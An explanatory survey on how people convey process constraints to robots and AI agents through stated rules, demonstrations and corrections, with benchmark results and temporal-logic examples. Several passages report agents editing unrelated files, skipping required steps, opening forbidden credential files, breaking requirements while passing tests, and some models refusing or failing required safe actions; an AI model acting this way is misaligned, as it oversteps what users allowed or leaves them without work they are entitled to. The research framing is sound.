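# Rules, demonstrations and corrections as ways to convey constraints on how a task is done

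## Constraints on how a task is done, and three ways to convey them

People who delegate a task to a robot or an AI agent usually care how it gets done as well as whether it gets done. Someone who asks a household robot for a drink expects it not to swing the glass over a laptop. A programmer who asks a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) to fix a bug expects it to leave unrelated files alone. The three main ways to convey such expectations are to state a rule, demonstrate the task, or correct the system when it goes wrong. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and software engineering have studied all three, using terms that overlap and sometimes conflict.

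A process constraint is a limit on how a system carries out a task. A required outcome concerns only the final state, so a system can achieve the outcome and still break the constraint. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, describes a robot that has to put an apple on a plate and finds that the plate is stained. The person wants the stains removed before the food touches the plate. If the robot puts the apple down first and wipes the plate afterwards, it breaks this constraint, but a check of the final state would not detect the mistake because the apple is on a clean plate.

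*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that fix the same bug and pass the same tests. Only one of them leaves the functions that other programs call unchanged, reproduces the bug before patching it, adds a test to catch the bug if it returns, and reports the commands it ran. In the paper's evaluation of 19 agent set-ups on 358 tasks, the best one solved 43.6% of the tasks and kept 70.1% of the individual constraints, but it passed every item on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. It therefore fixed the bug but failed some item in at least 24.6% of tasks. The all-or-nothing count is harsh because one missing line in a report counts as much as a broken interface.

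A score based only on the end state cannot show whether an agent followed constraints on how to do the task. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) re-examined agent runs with perfect outcome scores. In 128 of 140 runs by Claude models, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its protocol forbade. That breach may do little harm, but it could not be seen from the outcome score.

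### Kinds of constraint

Some process constraints are hard limits: no gain elsewhere excuses a breach. Others are soft preferences, which the person would like the system to keep but would give up if keeping them cost too much. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, use both in one motion planner for a robot arm. Collisions are out of the question, so the planner considers only collision-free paths. Carrying a cup of water above a laptop is merely costly. Among the collision-free paths, the planner looks for the one with the lowest value of

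motion cost + λ × (risk added up along the path),

where λ sets how long a detour a given amount of risk is worth. At the top of the scale the line between hard and soft blurs. The planner turns each severity score between 0 and 1 into a cost along a very steep curve: at the published settings, and before distance reduces it, a severity of 0.5 costs 25 and a severity of 0.99 costs about 134,000. In practice that works as a ban. In principle the planner would still cross the laptop if every other path cost more.

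Constraints also differ in what they restrict. A constraint on a state rules out a condition at every moment, such as an open drink above a laptop. A constraint on an action forbids or requires an act. For example, it may forbid editing files outside one folder. Coding agents can break this kind of constraint even when they appear to finish the job. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) recorded changes to unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks. A constraint on order restricts the sequence of actions, as in "run the tests before you commit" (to commit is to record a change in the project's history). An agent that commits before running the tests breaks this constraint, even though it does both things and leaves the same files behind.

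To check order, an evaluator has to look at particular moments in the run. Lu and colleagues tie each safety condition to a risky step and test it either before that step (the plate is clean before the apple goes on) or after it (the stove is off after cooking). Systems seem to do worst on order. InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model in their 2025 tests, met 81.8% of the conditions tested after a risky step and 18.3% of those tested before one. Coding agents tested by Zhu and colleagues showed a similar weakness. They kept 66.6% of the limits on what code they could change but 50.1% of the constraints on workflow, perhaps because an agent that does little keeps most prohibitions by default. *AgentLens* (2026) collected reviews of coding runs, and at least 15 of 32 reported skipped or merged steps, edits before approval, or a failure to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues' results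 on order are noisier than their other results, because the language model that graded the runs agreed least with human engineers on items about ordering and priority.

Every constraint also has a scope, meaning the situations in which it applies, including its exceptions. The robot arm in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) may not tilt its hand while it holds a cup of water over books, but it may while it holds a dry sponge. Lee and colleagues also consider the layout of the room. If a shelf stands between the water and the laptop, a path above the shelf carries less risk. "Keep drinks away from the laptop" is therefore a rough version of what a person means. A system that learns only those words will sometimes do things the person meant to forbid and sometimes avoid things the person would have allowed.

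### An example: four routes to a desk

A small example lets us compare the channels on equal terms. A robot has to carry an open drink to a desk by one of four routes.

| Route | Where it goes | Length |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | over a laptop | 4 |
| R2 | over a rug | 5 |
| R3 | past a sofa | 6 |
| R4 | through the hall | 8 |

The user's real constraint is that open drinks never pass above electronics. This is a hard limit on a state, and it rules out only R1 of the four routes. The user does not mind the rug, the sofa or the hall, and prefers the shortest remaining route, R2. A robot that has no information about the constraint and only minimises route length will take R1.

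The constraint applies beyond this one trip. It covers a games console as well as the laptop, but not a sealed bottle, which may travel by R1. So a robot that merely stops using R1 may not have learned the constraint, even if it now does this task perfectly.

### Three channels

A channel is a way for a person to convey a constraint. With a stated rule, the person puts the constraint into words or a formal language before the system acts, such as "never carry an open drink over electronics." Programmers do this in context files such as AGENTS.md, which coding tools load at the start of a session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues gathered 621 versions of such files from 268 software projects for *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026). With a demonstration, the person gives an example of the whole task done acceptably, for instance by carrying the drink along R2. With a correction, the person changes,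 interrupts or objects to something the system did or is about to do, for instance by pushing the arm aside as it turns towards the laptop.

Existing taxonomies make similar distinctions. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) separates demonstration, which requires the teacher to perform the task, from advice, which does not. It divides advice into general advice, which a person can give before learning starts, and contextual advice, whose meaning depends on when the person gives it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses nine dimensions. The most useful for constraints are the person's intent (to evaluate, instruct or describe), whether the input refers to behaviour the person has observed or only imagined, and whether it stands alone or relates one behaviour to another.

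| Channel | What the person supplies | When | What the system must infer | Place in the taxonomy of Metz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | The constraint itself, in words or code | Before the system acts | What the words refer to, and which exceptions go without saying | Describes; can cover cases nobody has observed |
| Demonstration | One acceptable run of the task | Usually before the system acts | Which properties of the run mattered, and what the person was avoiding | Instructs; stands alone |
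| Correction | A change, interruption or objection | During or after the system's run | What was wrong, and how far the objection extends | Instructs; relates to observed behaviour |

Several everyday inputs are hard to classify. When someone edits a language model's draft, the edited text counts as a correction, even though it looks like a demonstration, because the system can compare it with its own draft and the differences show what the person objected to. If the person discards the draft and writes a new text without referring to it, the result is closer to a demonstration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes corrections made after the act from interventions made during it. After an intervention, the system can only estimate what it would have done otherwise.

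A spoken "no, lower" is a correction rather than a stated rule, even though it uses words, because it responds to a movement and makes sense only relative to the cup's height at that moment. Najar and Chetouani would call it a corrective instruction. If the speaker adds "and always keep cups low near a screen", that addition states a rule for every later run.

An emergency stop is a correction in which a person objects to what is happening without indicating what should happen instead. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore treat it as a supplement to other feedback rather than as sufficient for learning a task.

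A choice between two outputs is the hardest case to classify. It is a borderline correction, because the person is responding to behaviour the system has already produced, but preferring one output does not mean objecting to the other. The two outputs may both keep the constraint or both break it.

### One formula for all three

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common account of these inputs. Whatever a person does to guide a robot, the robot can treat it as a choice from a set of options, and it can assume that the person tends to choose well. The probability that the person gives input c is

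P(c | r, C) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set C, and R(c) is the expected reward of the behaviour that c stands for.

Behaviour here means a trajectory, a complete course of action such as one trip with the drink. The reward function r gives each trajectory a number that reflects what the person wants, and it can include a constraint as a large penalty on trajectories that break it. C contains everything the person could have done instead of c, and often nobody lists these options explicitly. A grounding function links each option to the trajectory it stands for, or to a range of trajectories, in which case R(c) is their average reward. β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the person is choosing between R1 and R2 and objects to neither, and the reward is minus the length of the route. The person picks at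 random when β is 0, but picks the shorter R1 about 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 95% of the time when β is 3.

The robot uses the formula in reverse, starting with a degree of belief in each possible reward function. When it observes the input, it shifts its belief towards the reward functions under which that input would have been a good choice. As β grows without limit, the input becomes a set of inequalities requiring the person's choice to score at least as high as everything else in C.

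On this account the channels share one rule of inference. They differ in the set of options and in what each option stands for.

| Input | The options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | The sentences the person might have used | All trajectories that fit the sentence, each equally likely |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's own trajectory, bent smoothly to follow the push |
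| Edited draft | The original and the improved version | That version |
| Emergency stop | Stop, or do nothing | The run up to the stop followed by standing still, or the run as planned |
| Choice between two outputs | The two outputs | That output |

In the drink example, a user who carries the glass along R2 has chosen from four routes. A user who presses the stop button has chosen between completing R1 and stopping halfway along it. The two inputs give the robot different information, even though the same constraint motivates both. Robots use different learning rules to infer constraints from demonstrations and from physical corrections.

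The account also explains why reading a sentence literally can go wrong. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", as Jeon and colleagues point out, but someone who wanted it to stay put would have said so. The sentences a person chose not to say are therefore also evidence of what they want. So is their choice of channel. A person who hits the stop button has chosen not to nudge the arm or speak, which suggests that stopping was the better remedy.

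The formula has two weaknesses when applied to constraints. First, the robot has to guess which options the user had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. If a chair blocked R1 on the day of the demonstration, the user didn't have all four routes to choose from, and a robot that assumes they did will mistake the detour for a preference. Second, the formula is built on rewards, so it fits soft preferences more naturally than hard limits. As in the planner by Lee and colleagues, a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for breaking a constraint.

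### Misses, overgeneralisation and burden

An attempt to convey a constraint can fail in three ways. A miss occurs when the constraint applies and the system breaks it, as when the robot takes R1 with an open drink. Overgeneralisation occurs when the system applies the constraint where the person did not intend it, and so avoids acceptable behaviour. For example, the robot might avoid the rug as well as the laptop, or refuse to carry a sealed bottle along R1. Burden is the time, effort, skill and attention a person needs to use a channel.

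A count of the times a robot causes harm means little without a count of its needless refusals, because a robot that never moves causes no harm. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures both. Its benchmark has 91 household scenes in which following the instruction would cause harm, and 12 similar scenes in which nothing is at risk and a refusal counts as an error. Some of the models tested turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. These models caused little harm, but only because they could rarely do the tasks. After Chang and colleagues trained them on harmless versions of the tasks, they completed more of the safe scenes and did more damage in the dangerous ones.

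*HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home with alarms and connected appliances, shows a similar split. Models took a forbidden action in 42 of 122 failed episodes. The open-weight model Gemma avoided such violations but made only one of 20 required emergency calls and never shut off a real water leak. It therefore helps to report completion (whether the task got done) separately from compliance (whether the system kept the constraints while doing it). Both benchmarks measure general caution, since no user in them had tried to teach the model a particular constraint. Inaction can also come from a lack of skill as easily as from applying a constraint too broadly.

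Burden is harder to reduce to one number. Metz and colleagues divide it into mental load, time, and the knowledge a person needs, and suggest measuring the load with questionnaires and response times. Kaufmann and colleagues rank inputs by how involved the person is. Watching and judging involves them least, sharing control with the system involves them more, and producing the behaviour themselves involves them most. In the drink example, the demonstrator has to be able to carry the glass to the desk, and whoever writes a rule has to think of laptops before anything has gone wrong. Pushing the arm to correct it takes a second, but the user has to be there when the robot turns towards the laptop.

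## Finding the constraints people do not think to state

A tacit constraint is one that a person follows or expects but does not state, because it does not come to mind or is hard to put into words. A demonstration may convey such a constraint without anyone noticing, but someone must identify it before anyone can write a rule about it or check whether the system learned it.

### Why people leave constraints out

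People omit constraints for at least four reasons. They may assume others share their background knowledge, have a skill they cannot describe, fail to foresee a situation, or have no settled standard until they see some output.

People usually leave out what they expect a listener to know. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give the example request "Delete old documents to free up space." The person making this request does not want to lose active projects or files that have no backup, and would find it odd to have to say so. Sometimes only a small group shares this knowledge. *PRAXIS* (2026), a system that gives project knowledge to coding agents, deals with conventions that developers follow but never documented, such as what one part of a program may assume about another. After a few years on a project, a developer may forget that newcomers do not know these conventions.

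Skill is a different obstacle. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for agents that learn from professionals, applies this point to expert work, much of which experts cannot fully articulate. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) summarises the sociologist Harry Collins's distinction between tacit knowledge that originates in the body and tacit knowledge that originates in society. Knowing how firmly to grip a full glass is bodily, while knowing not to carry it over a colleague's laptop is social, and most people could put the latter into words if asked.

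Other constraints go unstated because nobody imagined the case. Test suites for coding benchmarks give a rough idea of how hard it is to foresee cases, since they are written to cover what a task requires. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 agent runs that had passed such suites and found that 1,545 (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task. In one task, the agent had to let programs assign values to an array in steps, including backwards. The official tests always copied values from a separate list, so they missed a bug that appeared when a program assigned an array to itself in reverse. The requirements came from the task descriptions, so the figure counts what test writers failed to check, not what users failed to say, but it suggests that even careful specialists miss a good deal.

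Finally, people form some standards only once they have something to judge. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) follows a public-sector machine-learning project whose participants could not always say in advance what would make the system's classifications useful. Some expectations became explicit only when they examined concrete results, and others only later, when the component had to work with real data and other teams.

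People also hold back constraints they could state. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), participants who knew what they wanted changed on a screen sometimes said nothing because they feared the system would also rebuild the parts they liked.

### How much experts omit

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for identifying the steps and decisions involved in skilled work. Surgical educators have used it to count what experts leave out when they teach.

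Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. An analyst then went through the recordings with them and asked what they had been deciding at each point. The researchers used these interviews to build a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of 16 decisions, then scored the original teaching against both. One decision is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, which is a process constraint.

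A later study led by Sullivan, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), repeated the exercise with three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck. It improved the design by recruiting three more surgeons to help establish the reference list, so the list did not depend only on the experts being tested.

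| Share the experts described while teaching | Colonoscopy, 2008 | Cricothyrotomy, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | 46–61% of steps | 49% of action steps |
| How to do it | 26–50% of steps | 13% of action steps |
| Decisions | 25–43% | 27% |

The experts were much better at naming an action than at explaining how to do it. This matters for process constraints because a limit on how to perform a step is more likely to appear in the explanation than in the name. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gap to automation. With years of practice, knowledge a surgeon once held as facts becomes routines that run outside awareness, and the separate steps blend together.

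Prompting recovered much of this knowledge. In the 2014 study, the experts described 44% of the reference steps when they recalled the procedure unaided, and 66% once the interviewer prompted them. Part of what looks like Polanyi's inexpressible knowledge is therefore only knowledge that did not come to mind. Some of the remaining third may be hard to express, and some may be steps that other surgeons considered essential and these three did not.

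Each study has only three experts, so the percentages are rough. In the 2008 study, a single analyst did all the interviews, and there was no agreed standard for a colonoscopy to check the list against. The counts also cover every essential step, such as positioning the patient, not only constraints. Nobody seems to have counted omitted constraints separately.

Some evidence suggests that filling the gaps helps learners. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn cricothyrotomy from either the usual course or one based on interviews with six trauma surgeons. The interview-based group scored 17.75 out of 19 when performing the procedure on a model, compared with 15.14 for the usual-course group, but the groups did not differ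 significantly on a written test. The study design favoured the interview-based course, because one of the interviewed surgeons taught it and the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching material.

### Standards that change as people judge output

An interview can only recover a standard that the person already has. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues, describes what happens when the standard is still forming, which it calls criteria drift. Nine practitioners who had built products on language models tried a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output. The model was supposed to list up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. Participants marked outputs good or bad while the tool proposed criteria and wrote checks to match their marks.

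Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants agreed on the wording of a rule banning hashtags but disagreed about its scope. One decided, only after grading several outputs, that if a tweet contained #Nike, the model should leave Nike out altogether. The other wanted Nike in the list, but without the hash sign. The tool gave both the same check for the hash character, which suited only the second participant.

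Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to find their criteria. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found this very useful, and one discovered rules that were not in the prompt. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said afterwards that the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first.

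Looking at output can also shift people's standards towards whatever the system produces. Two of Shankar's participants began by failing any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. We can't tell from the study whether they had never minded the odd exception or had lowered their standard to fit the model, and the difference is important for a safety constraint. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* similarly reports that outputs people judged "plausible" could become benchmarks. Shankar's participants were grading finished text, so applying the result to how an agent works is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

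Later work has found drift over longer periods. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and either pick the better one or say that both are bad. The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024 and covered models whose versions did not change. Verdicts on whether the answers were good enough grew stricter, while comparisons between models held steady. This is a problem for finding constraints, because asking people "is this acceptable?" calls for the kind of verdict that drifted.

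Using an output can also change a person's view of it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) collected 182 conversations between eight people and language models over two weeks, along with ratings the participants gave at the time and again later. Some participants revised their ratings after they had run the code or cooked the recipe. Someone who approves a constraint at first may also see it differently after working with it for a week.

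### What omission costs

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle requests with ambiguous or missing information. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. One version gave the agent everything it needed. Each of the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The constraints covered permitted actions, access and approval rules, and things the agent had to preserve. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and handles its tool calls.

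The evaluators scored completion and compliance separately, and counted a run as a success only if it passed both. They scored every run against the full original specification, including constraints the agent had never seen. In the permissions task, for example, an agent that opened a forbidden credentials file failed on compliance even if it set every permission correctly.

| What was unclear or missing | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Estimated success if questions got full answers (%) |
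|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Unclear constraints lowered completion by 2.1 percentage points and compliance by 73.0, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 points, but most runs stayed compliant. A user who forgets to state the goal will find out quickly because the work does not get done, but a user who forgets a constraint gets a finished task and no sign that anything went wrong.

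Leaving out the constraints raised the completion rate slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%. The rate rose by 5.7 to 6.9 percentage points for the two GPT-5.6 models and fell for the two DeepSeek models. Every run that completed its task broke a constraint, so the 4.7% of runs that complied with the constraints all failed the task.

When the constraints were stated, agents kept them in 98.7% of runs, so the fall reflects missing information rather than unwillingness to obey (agents elsewhere do break constraints they were told). Huang and colleagues also placed restricted tools in each environment that reached protected information or acted outside the constraints. In the ambiguous version of a scheduling task, the request banned clearly secret material, while the tool descriptions presented profile tools as resources for the job. The benchmark therefore shows how much compliance falls when constraints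 are left unstated and a forbidden shortcut is readily available. It does not estimate how often that happens in ordinary use.

One might hope that agents would ask about what they had not been told. The agents in these runs got no replies, so Huang and colleagues estimated what replies could have achieved:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F,

averaged over runs. C is 1 if the agent asked the user for information or permission and 0 if it did not. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the fully specified version of the same task. In other words, every run with a question in it gets the result that complete information would have brought. This is generous, since it assumes that one question, on any point, recovers everything missing.

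Even so, compliance with constraints rises by only 4.5 points on average, to 30.1%, whereas success with a missing goal rises by 24.1 points. The agents seldom asked about constraints. When the constraints were missing, no run succeeded without a question, so the whole 3.2-point gain in success comes from runs in which the agent asked one. Given a success rate of 76.5% with full information, this implies that agents asked a question in roughly 4% of runs, if the tasks that prompted questions were of average difficulty.

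The likely explanation is that an agent that does not know what file to produce has to ask or guess, while one that does not know a folder is off limits can open it and carry on. *PRAXIS* reports a coding agent that lacked a project's unwritten conventions, finished with full confidence and submitted well-formed code that failed every test. How often a model asks also depends on the harness. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the NullClaw harness produced questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs, against 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses.

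Assistants that ask more often can still miss unstated requirements. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models as shopping assistants on 662 tasks, with some requirements in the request, some in a customer profile and some available only by asking the customer. GPT-5.4 asked the customer something in every task, but met only 70.9% of the requirements it had to ask about, compared with 88.1% of those in the request. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy fell from 51.8% when the request implied at most one requirement without stating it to 27.2% when it implied three or more. Accuracy did not fall in this way when more requirements were stated plainly. These results suggest that the difficulty comes from requirements being implicit rather than from their number, though the tasks concern which product to buy, not how to act.

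Agents can also infer some unstated constraints from their surroundings. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested this in February 2026 with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Each scenario contains clues that an agent can find by looking. For example, it can check whether files have a backup before deleting them. The agent cannot ask the user anything, and it passes only if it meets every criterion. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. In the 56 scenarios about irreversible harm, which come closest to process constraints, the best was Claude Opus 4.5 with 50.0%. A common fault in runs that met only some criteria was acting on the initial state without looking around.

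Those scores come from models that newer ones have since replaced, and they are lower because of how the scenarios were selected. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Many criteria also concern the result rather than the process, such as centring the sound balance when two people share a pair of earphones. The 48.3% is best read as a score on hard cases, not as the share of unstated wishes that agents respect.

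### Drawing constraints out before choosing a channel

Agents rarely ask about unstated constraints, so a colleague or developer has to ask the user, or the user can work alone with a list of questions. Three kinds of question cover the four causes of omission reasonably well, though the evidence for them is uneven.

The interview starts with the person describing the last time they did the task, in order, with the interviewer pausing at each step. Campbell and colleagues asked their surgeons about the goal, the equipment, the steps, the conditions for choosing each alternative, the standards for success, and when not to do the procedure at all. The last question is useful for finding constraints because it is directly about scope. In the drink example, the interviewer might ask why the user walked across the rug when the way past the laptop was shorter.

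This step has the best support. Prompted interviews raised recall from 44% to 66% in the 2014 study, although they combined several techniques, so the gain cannot be credited to the walk-through alone. A general request to remember more is not enough. The surgeons in the 2008 study described the procedure again straight afterwards, looking for anything they had left out, and still did not articulate everything. The method is also slow. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing one procedure, which is reasonable for a hospital but impractical for someone with a new household robot. How much a 15-minute version would recover is unknown.

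Next the interviewer asks when the task nearly went wrong, because a near-accident may bring out what people are guarding against, while routine cases bring out what they normally do. A user who remembers almost tipping coffee into a games console extends the constraint from laptops to electronics. Interviewers have long asked questions like this. The critical decision method asks experts to recall a critical incident, and *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* contrasts it with its own questions about ordinary anaesthesia cases. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* has interviewers ask, for each step of an operation, about errors the surgeon has made or seen. Neither source measures how many extra constraints the question yields, so the case for asking it rests on professional use and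 common sense. The question also can't uncover accidents that nobody has come close to having.

The last step is to show the person some runs, a few of them deliberately flawed, and ask what is wrong. It suits shared background, because people notice a breach of something they would never have thought to say, and it suits standards that form only in front of an example. For the drink, a set of simulated runs could include:

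- an open glass passing over the laptop
- an open glass passing over a games console
- a sealed bottle passing over the laptop
- an open glass taking the long way through the hall

Only the first two break the user's constraint. A user who calls the trip through the hall silly is saying that they prefer short routes. The set needs some acceptable runs so that the interviewer can learn where the constraint stops applying, as well as what it forbids.

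The closest evidence is the study by Shankar and colleagues, in which looking at outputs led five of nine people to new criteria. The outputs were an ordinary mix of good and bad, and no one has tested whether planted flaws work better. Participants in *Elicitive User Interfaces* said that a polished look discouraged them from thinking about changes, so rough sketches of a run may draw more objections than a smooth video. When someone feels that a run is wrong but can't say why, the interviewer can use triadic elicitation, an older technique that *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) describes. The person looks at three cases and says how two of them are alike and different from the third. If the cases are the two open glasses and the sealed bottle, the person will probably mention the lid.

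The main hazard of this step is drift, since a user who sees only the robot's own examples may come to accept its habits. As a partial safeguard, the interviewer can write down the reason for each objection at the time and show the user a few of the same runs again some weeks later. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) similarly used control ideas to separate changes in the raters from changes in what they were rating. If the user accepts a run they rejected before, the interviewer can ask whether the constraint was wrong or the user has got used to the robot.

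## Stating constraints as rules

Once a person knows what they want to forbid or require, they can write it as a rule. Najar and Chetouani trace this idea to the early decades of AI, when the first working advice-taking program, which played cards, used constraints written in the programming language LISP. In their account, an advice-taking system receives the advice, encodes it, converts it into a form it can act on, combines it with its existing knowledge, and evaluates it. Vague rules fail at the conversion step, because a rule stated in advance has to contain everything the system needs to act on it. The basic case is a user who writes a rule for one system, but rules can also grow out of past corrections, and AI developers use written principles to train models.

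### From "be careful with drinks" to a usable rule

"Be careful with drinks" names no act. A robot could follow it by carrying an open glass over the laptop very slowly. A usable rule names the act it forbids or requires, sets the scope with its exceptions, ranks the constraint against the goal, and tells the system what to do when it cannot keep the constraint. Three cases help to test each draft:

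- **A sealed bottle.** The user is happy for it to travel over the laptop by R1.
- **A switched-off laptop.** A spill would still ruin it, so an open glass should go over the rug by R2.
- **Only R1 is free.** Boxes block the other three routes, and the user would rather have no drink than have an open glass pass over the laptop.

A rule that names the act is "Do not carry drinks over the laptop." It protects the laptop whether it is on or off, but it forces a needless detour with the sealed bottle and leaves the games console unprotected. "Do not carry open drinks over electronics" covers the console and allows the bottle. But someone who thinks the danger is a live circuit might now decide that a switched-off laptop doesn't count, so the next draft adds "Electronics count whether they are on or off. A drink with a sealed lid is not open."

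The wording so far does not determine what the robot should do when only R1 is free, because it does not rank delivering the drink against keeping it away from electronics. Adding "This matters more than delivering the drink" makes the constraint a hard limit. For a soft preference, the user would instead state the largest acceptable detour, such as "Keep off the rug if the detour adds no more than 2 to the route." The robot would then carry the glass past the sofa, which adds 1 (6 instead of 5). If something blocked the way past the sofa, the robot could cross the rug, because the hall adds 3.

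A robot that ranks the two correctly can still do something unhelpful, such as driving in circles or leaving the glass on the floor. The last addition is "If no other route is free, stop, hold the glass upright and ask me."

| Draft | Sealed bottle | Switched-off laptop | Only R1 is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be careful with drinks" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Do not carry drinks over the laptop" | Needless detour | Right | Unclear |
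| "Do not carry open drinks over electronics" | Right | Probably right | Unclear |
| Adds "on or off" and the sealed lid | Right | Right | Unclear |
| Adds the priority | Right | Right | Laptop safe, but the robot has no next step |
| Adds "stop, hold the glass upright and ask me" | Right | Right | Right |

The final draft still has gaps. It is unclear whether a travel mug counts as covered, since its lid has a hole, or how close a glass beside the laptop must be to count as over it. The robot is also full of electronics, so on a literal reading it could never hold a drink above its own wheels. No sensible person would write an exception for that, and a user who tried to close every gap would never finish. When the user can reasonably stop depends on how much common sense the system has and which language the user writes the rule in.

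### Writing the rule in ordinary language

An ordinary sentence can express almost any constraint, including one that calls for judgement, and the user needs no training to write it, but the reader has to work out exactly what it covers. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) gives examples from the instruction files of coding agents. "Use pytest" (a testing tool) applies only to backend tests because it appears under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing packages) could rule out only its rival npm or every rival, and it could apply to the whole project or to one folder.

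Even specialists overlook such gaps in their own wording. In a survey on how well people understand formal logic, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) wrote that a blue light "will turn on", meaning that it would be on now or later. Some participants reasonably thought the light had to change from off to on.

### Writing it in temporal logic

Temporal logic avoids this ambiguity by giving each expression about time an exact definition. Software engineers use it to verify programs, and roboticists use it to generate plans. In linear temporal logic, the standard version, a run is a sequence of steps, and each basic statement is true or false at each step. Four operators extend the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →):

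| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G x | x holds at this step and every later one ("always") |
| F x | x holds at this step or some later one ("eventually") |
| X x | x holds at the next step |
| x U y | y holds now or later, and x holds at every step until then ("until") |

Let "commit" be true at any step where the agent commits, and "tests" be true at any step where the tests pass. "Run the tests before you commit" then becomes

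(not commit) U tests.

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) teaches the same pattern with the example of a child who gets no cookie until the homework is done. Software can check the formula against a log of the agent's actions or search for a plan that satisfies it.

The formula also has consequences that its author may not have intended. It requires the tests to pass at some point, so an agent that edits a file and then stops, without testing or committing, breaks the rule. A weaker operator, W, drops that requirement and allows y never to happen as long as x holds throughout. Both versions also stop applying once the tests have passed. An agent could test, edit the code again and commit the untested edit. To cover every edit, the author has to write

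G (edit → ((not commit) W tests)),

which means that after any edit the agent may not commit until the tests pass. Trying the three formulas on short runs makes the differences visible:

| Run | (not commit) U tests | (not commit) W tests | The version for every edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit, tests, commit | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| edit, commit, tests | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| edit, then stop | Broken | Kept | Kept |
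| edit, tests, commit, edit, commit | Kept | Kept | Broken |

People often get such formulas wrong, even after training. Greenman and colleagues surveyed two university classes that had studied the logic and 29 researchers who had used it before. When translating English into formulas, both classes got 47% of their answers wrong and the researchers got 28% wrong. Translating formulas into English was easier. The classes got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Participants could not use software to check what their formulas meant, which may have raised the error rates.

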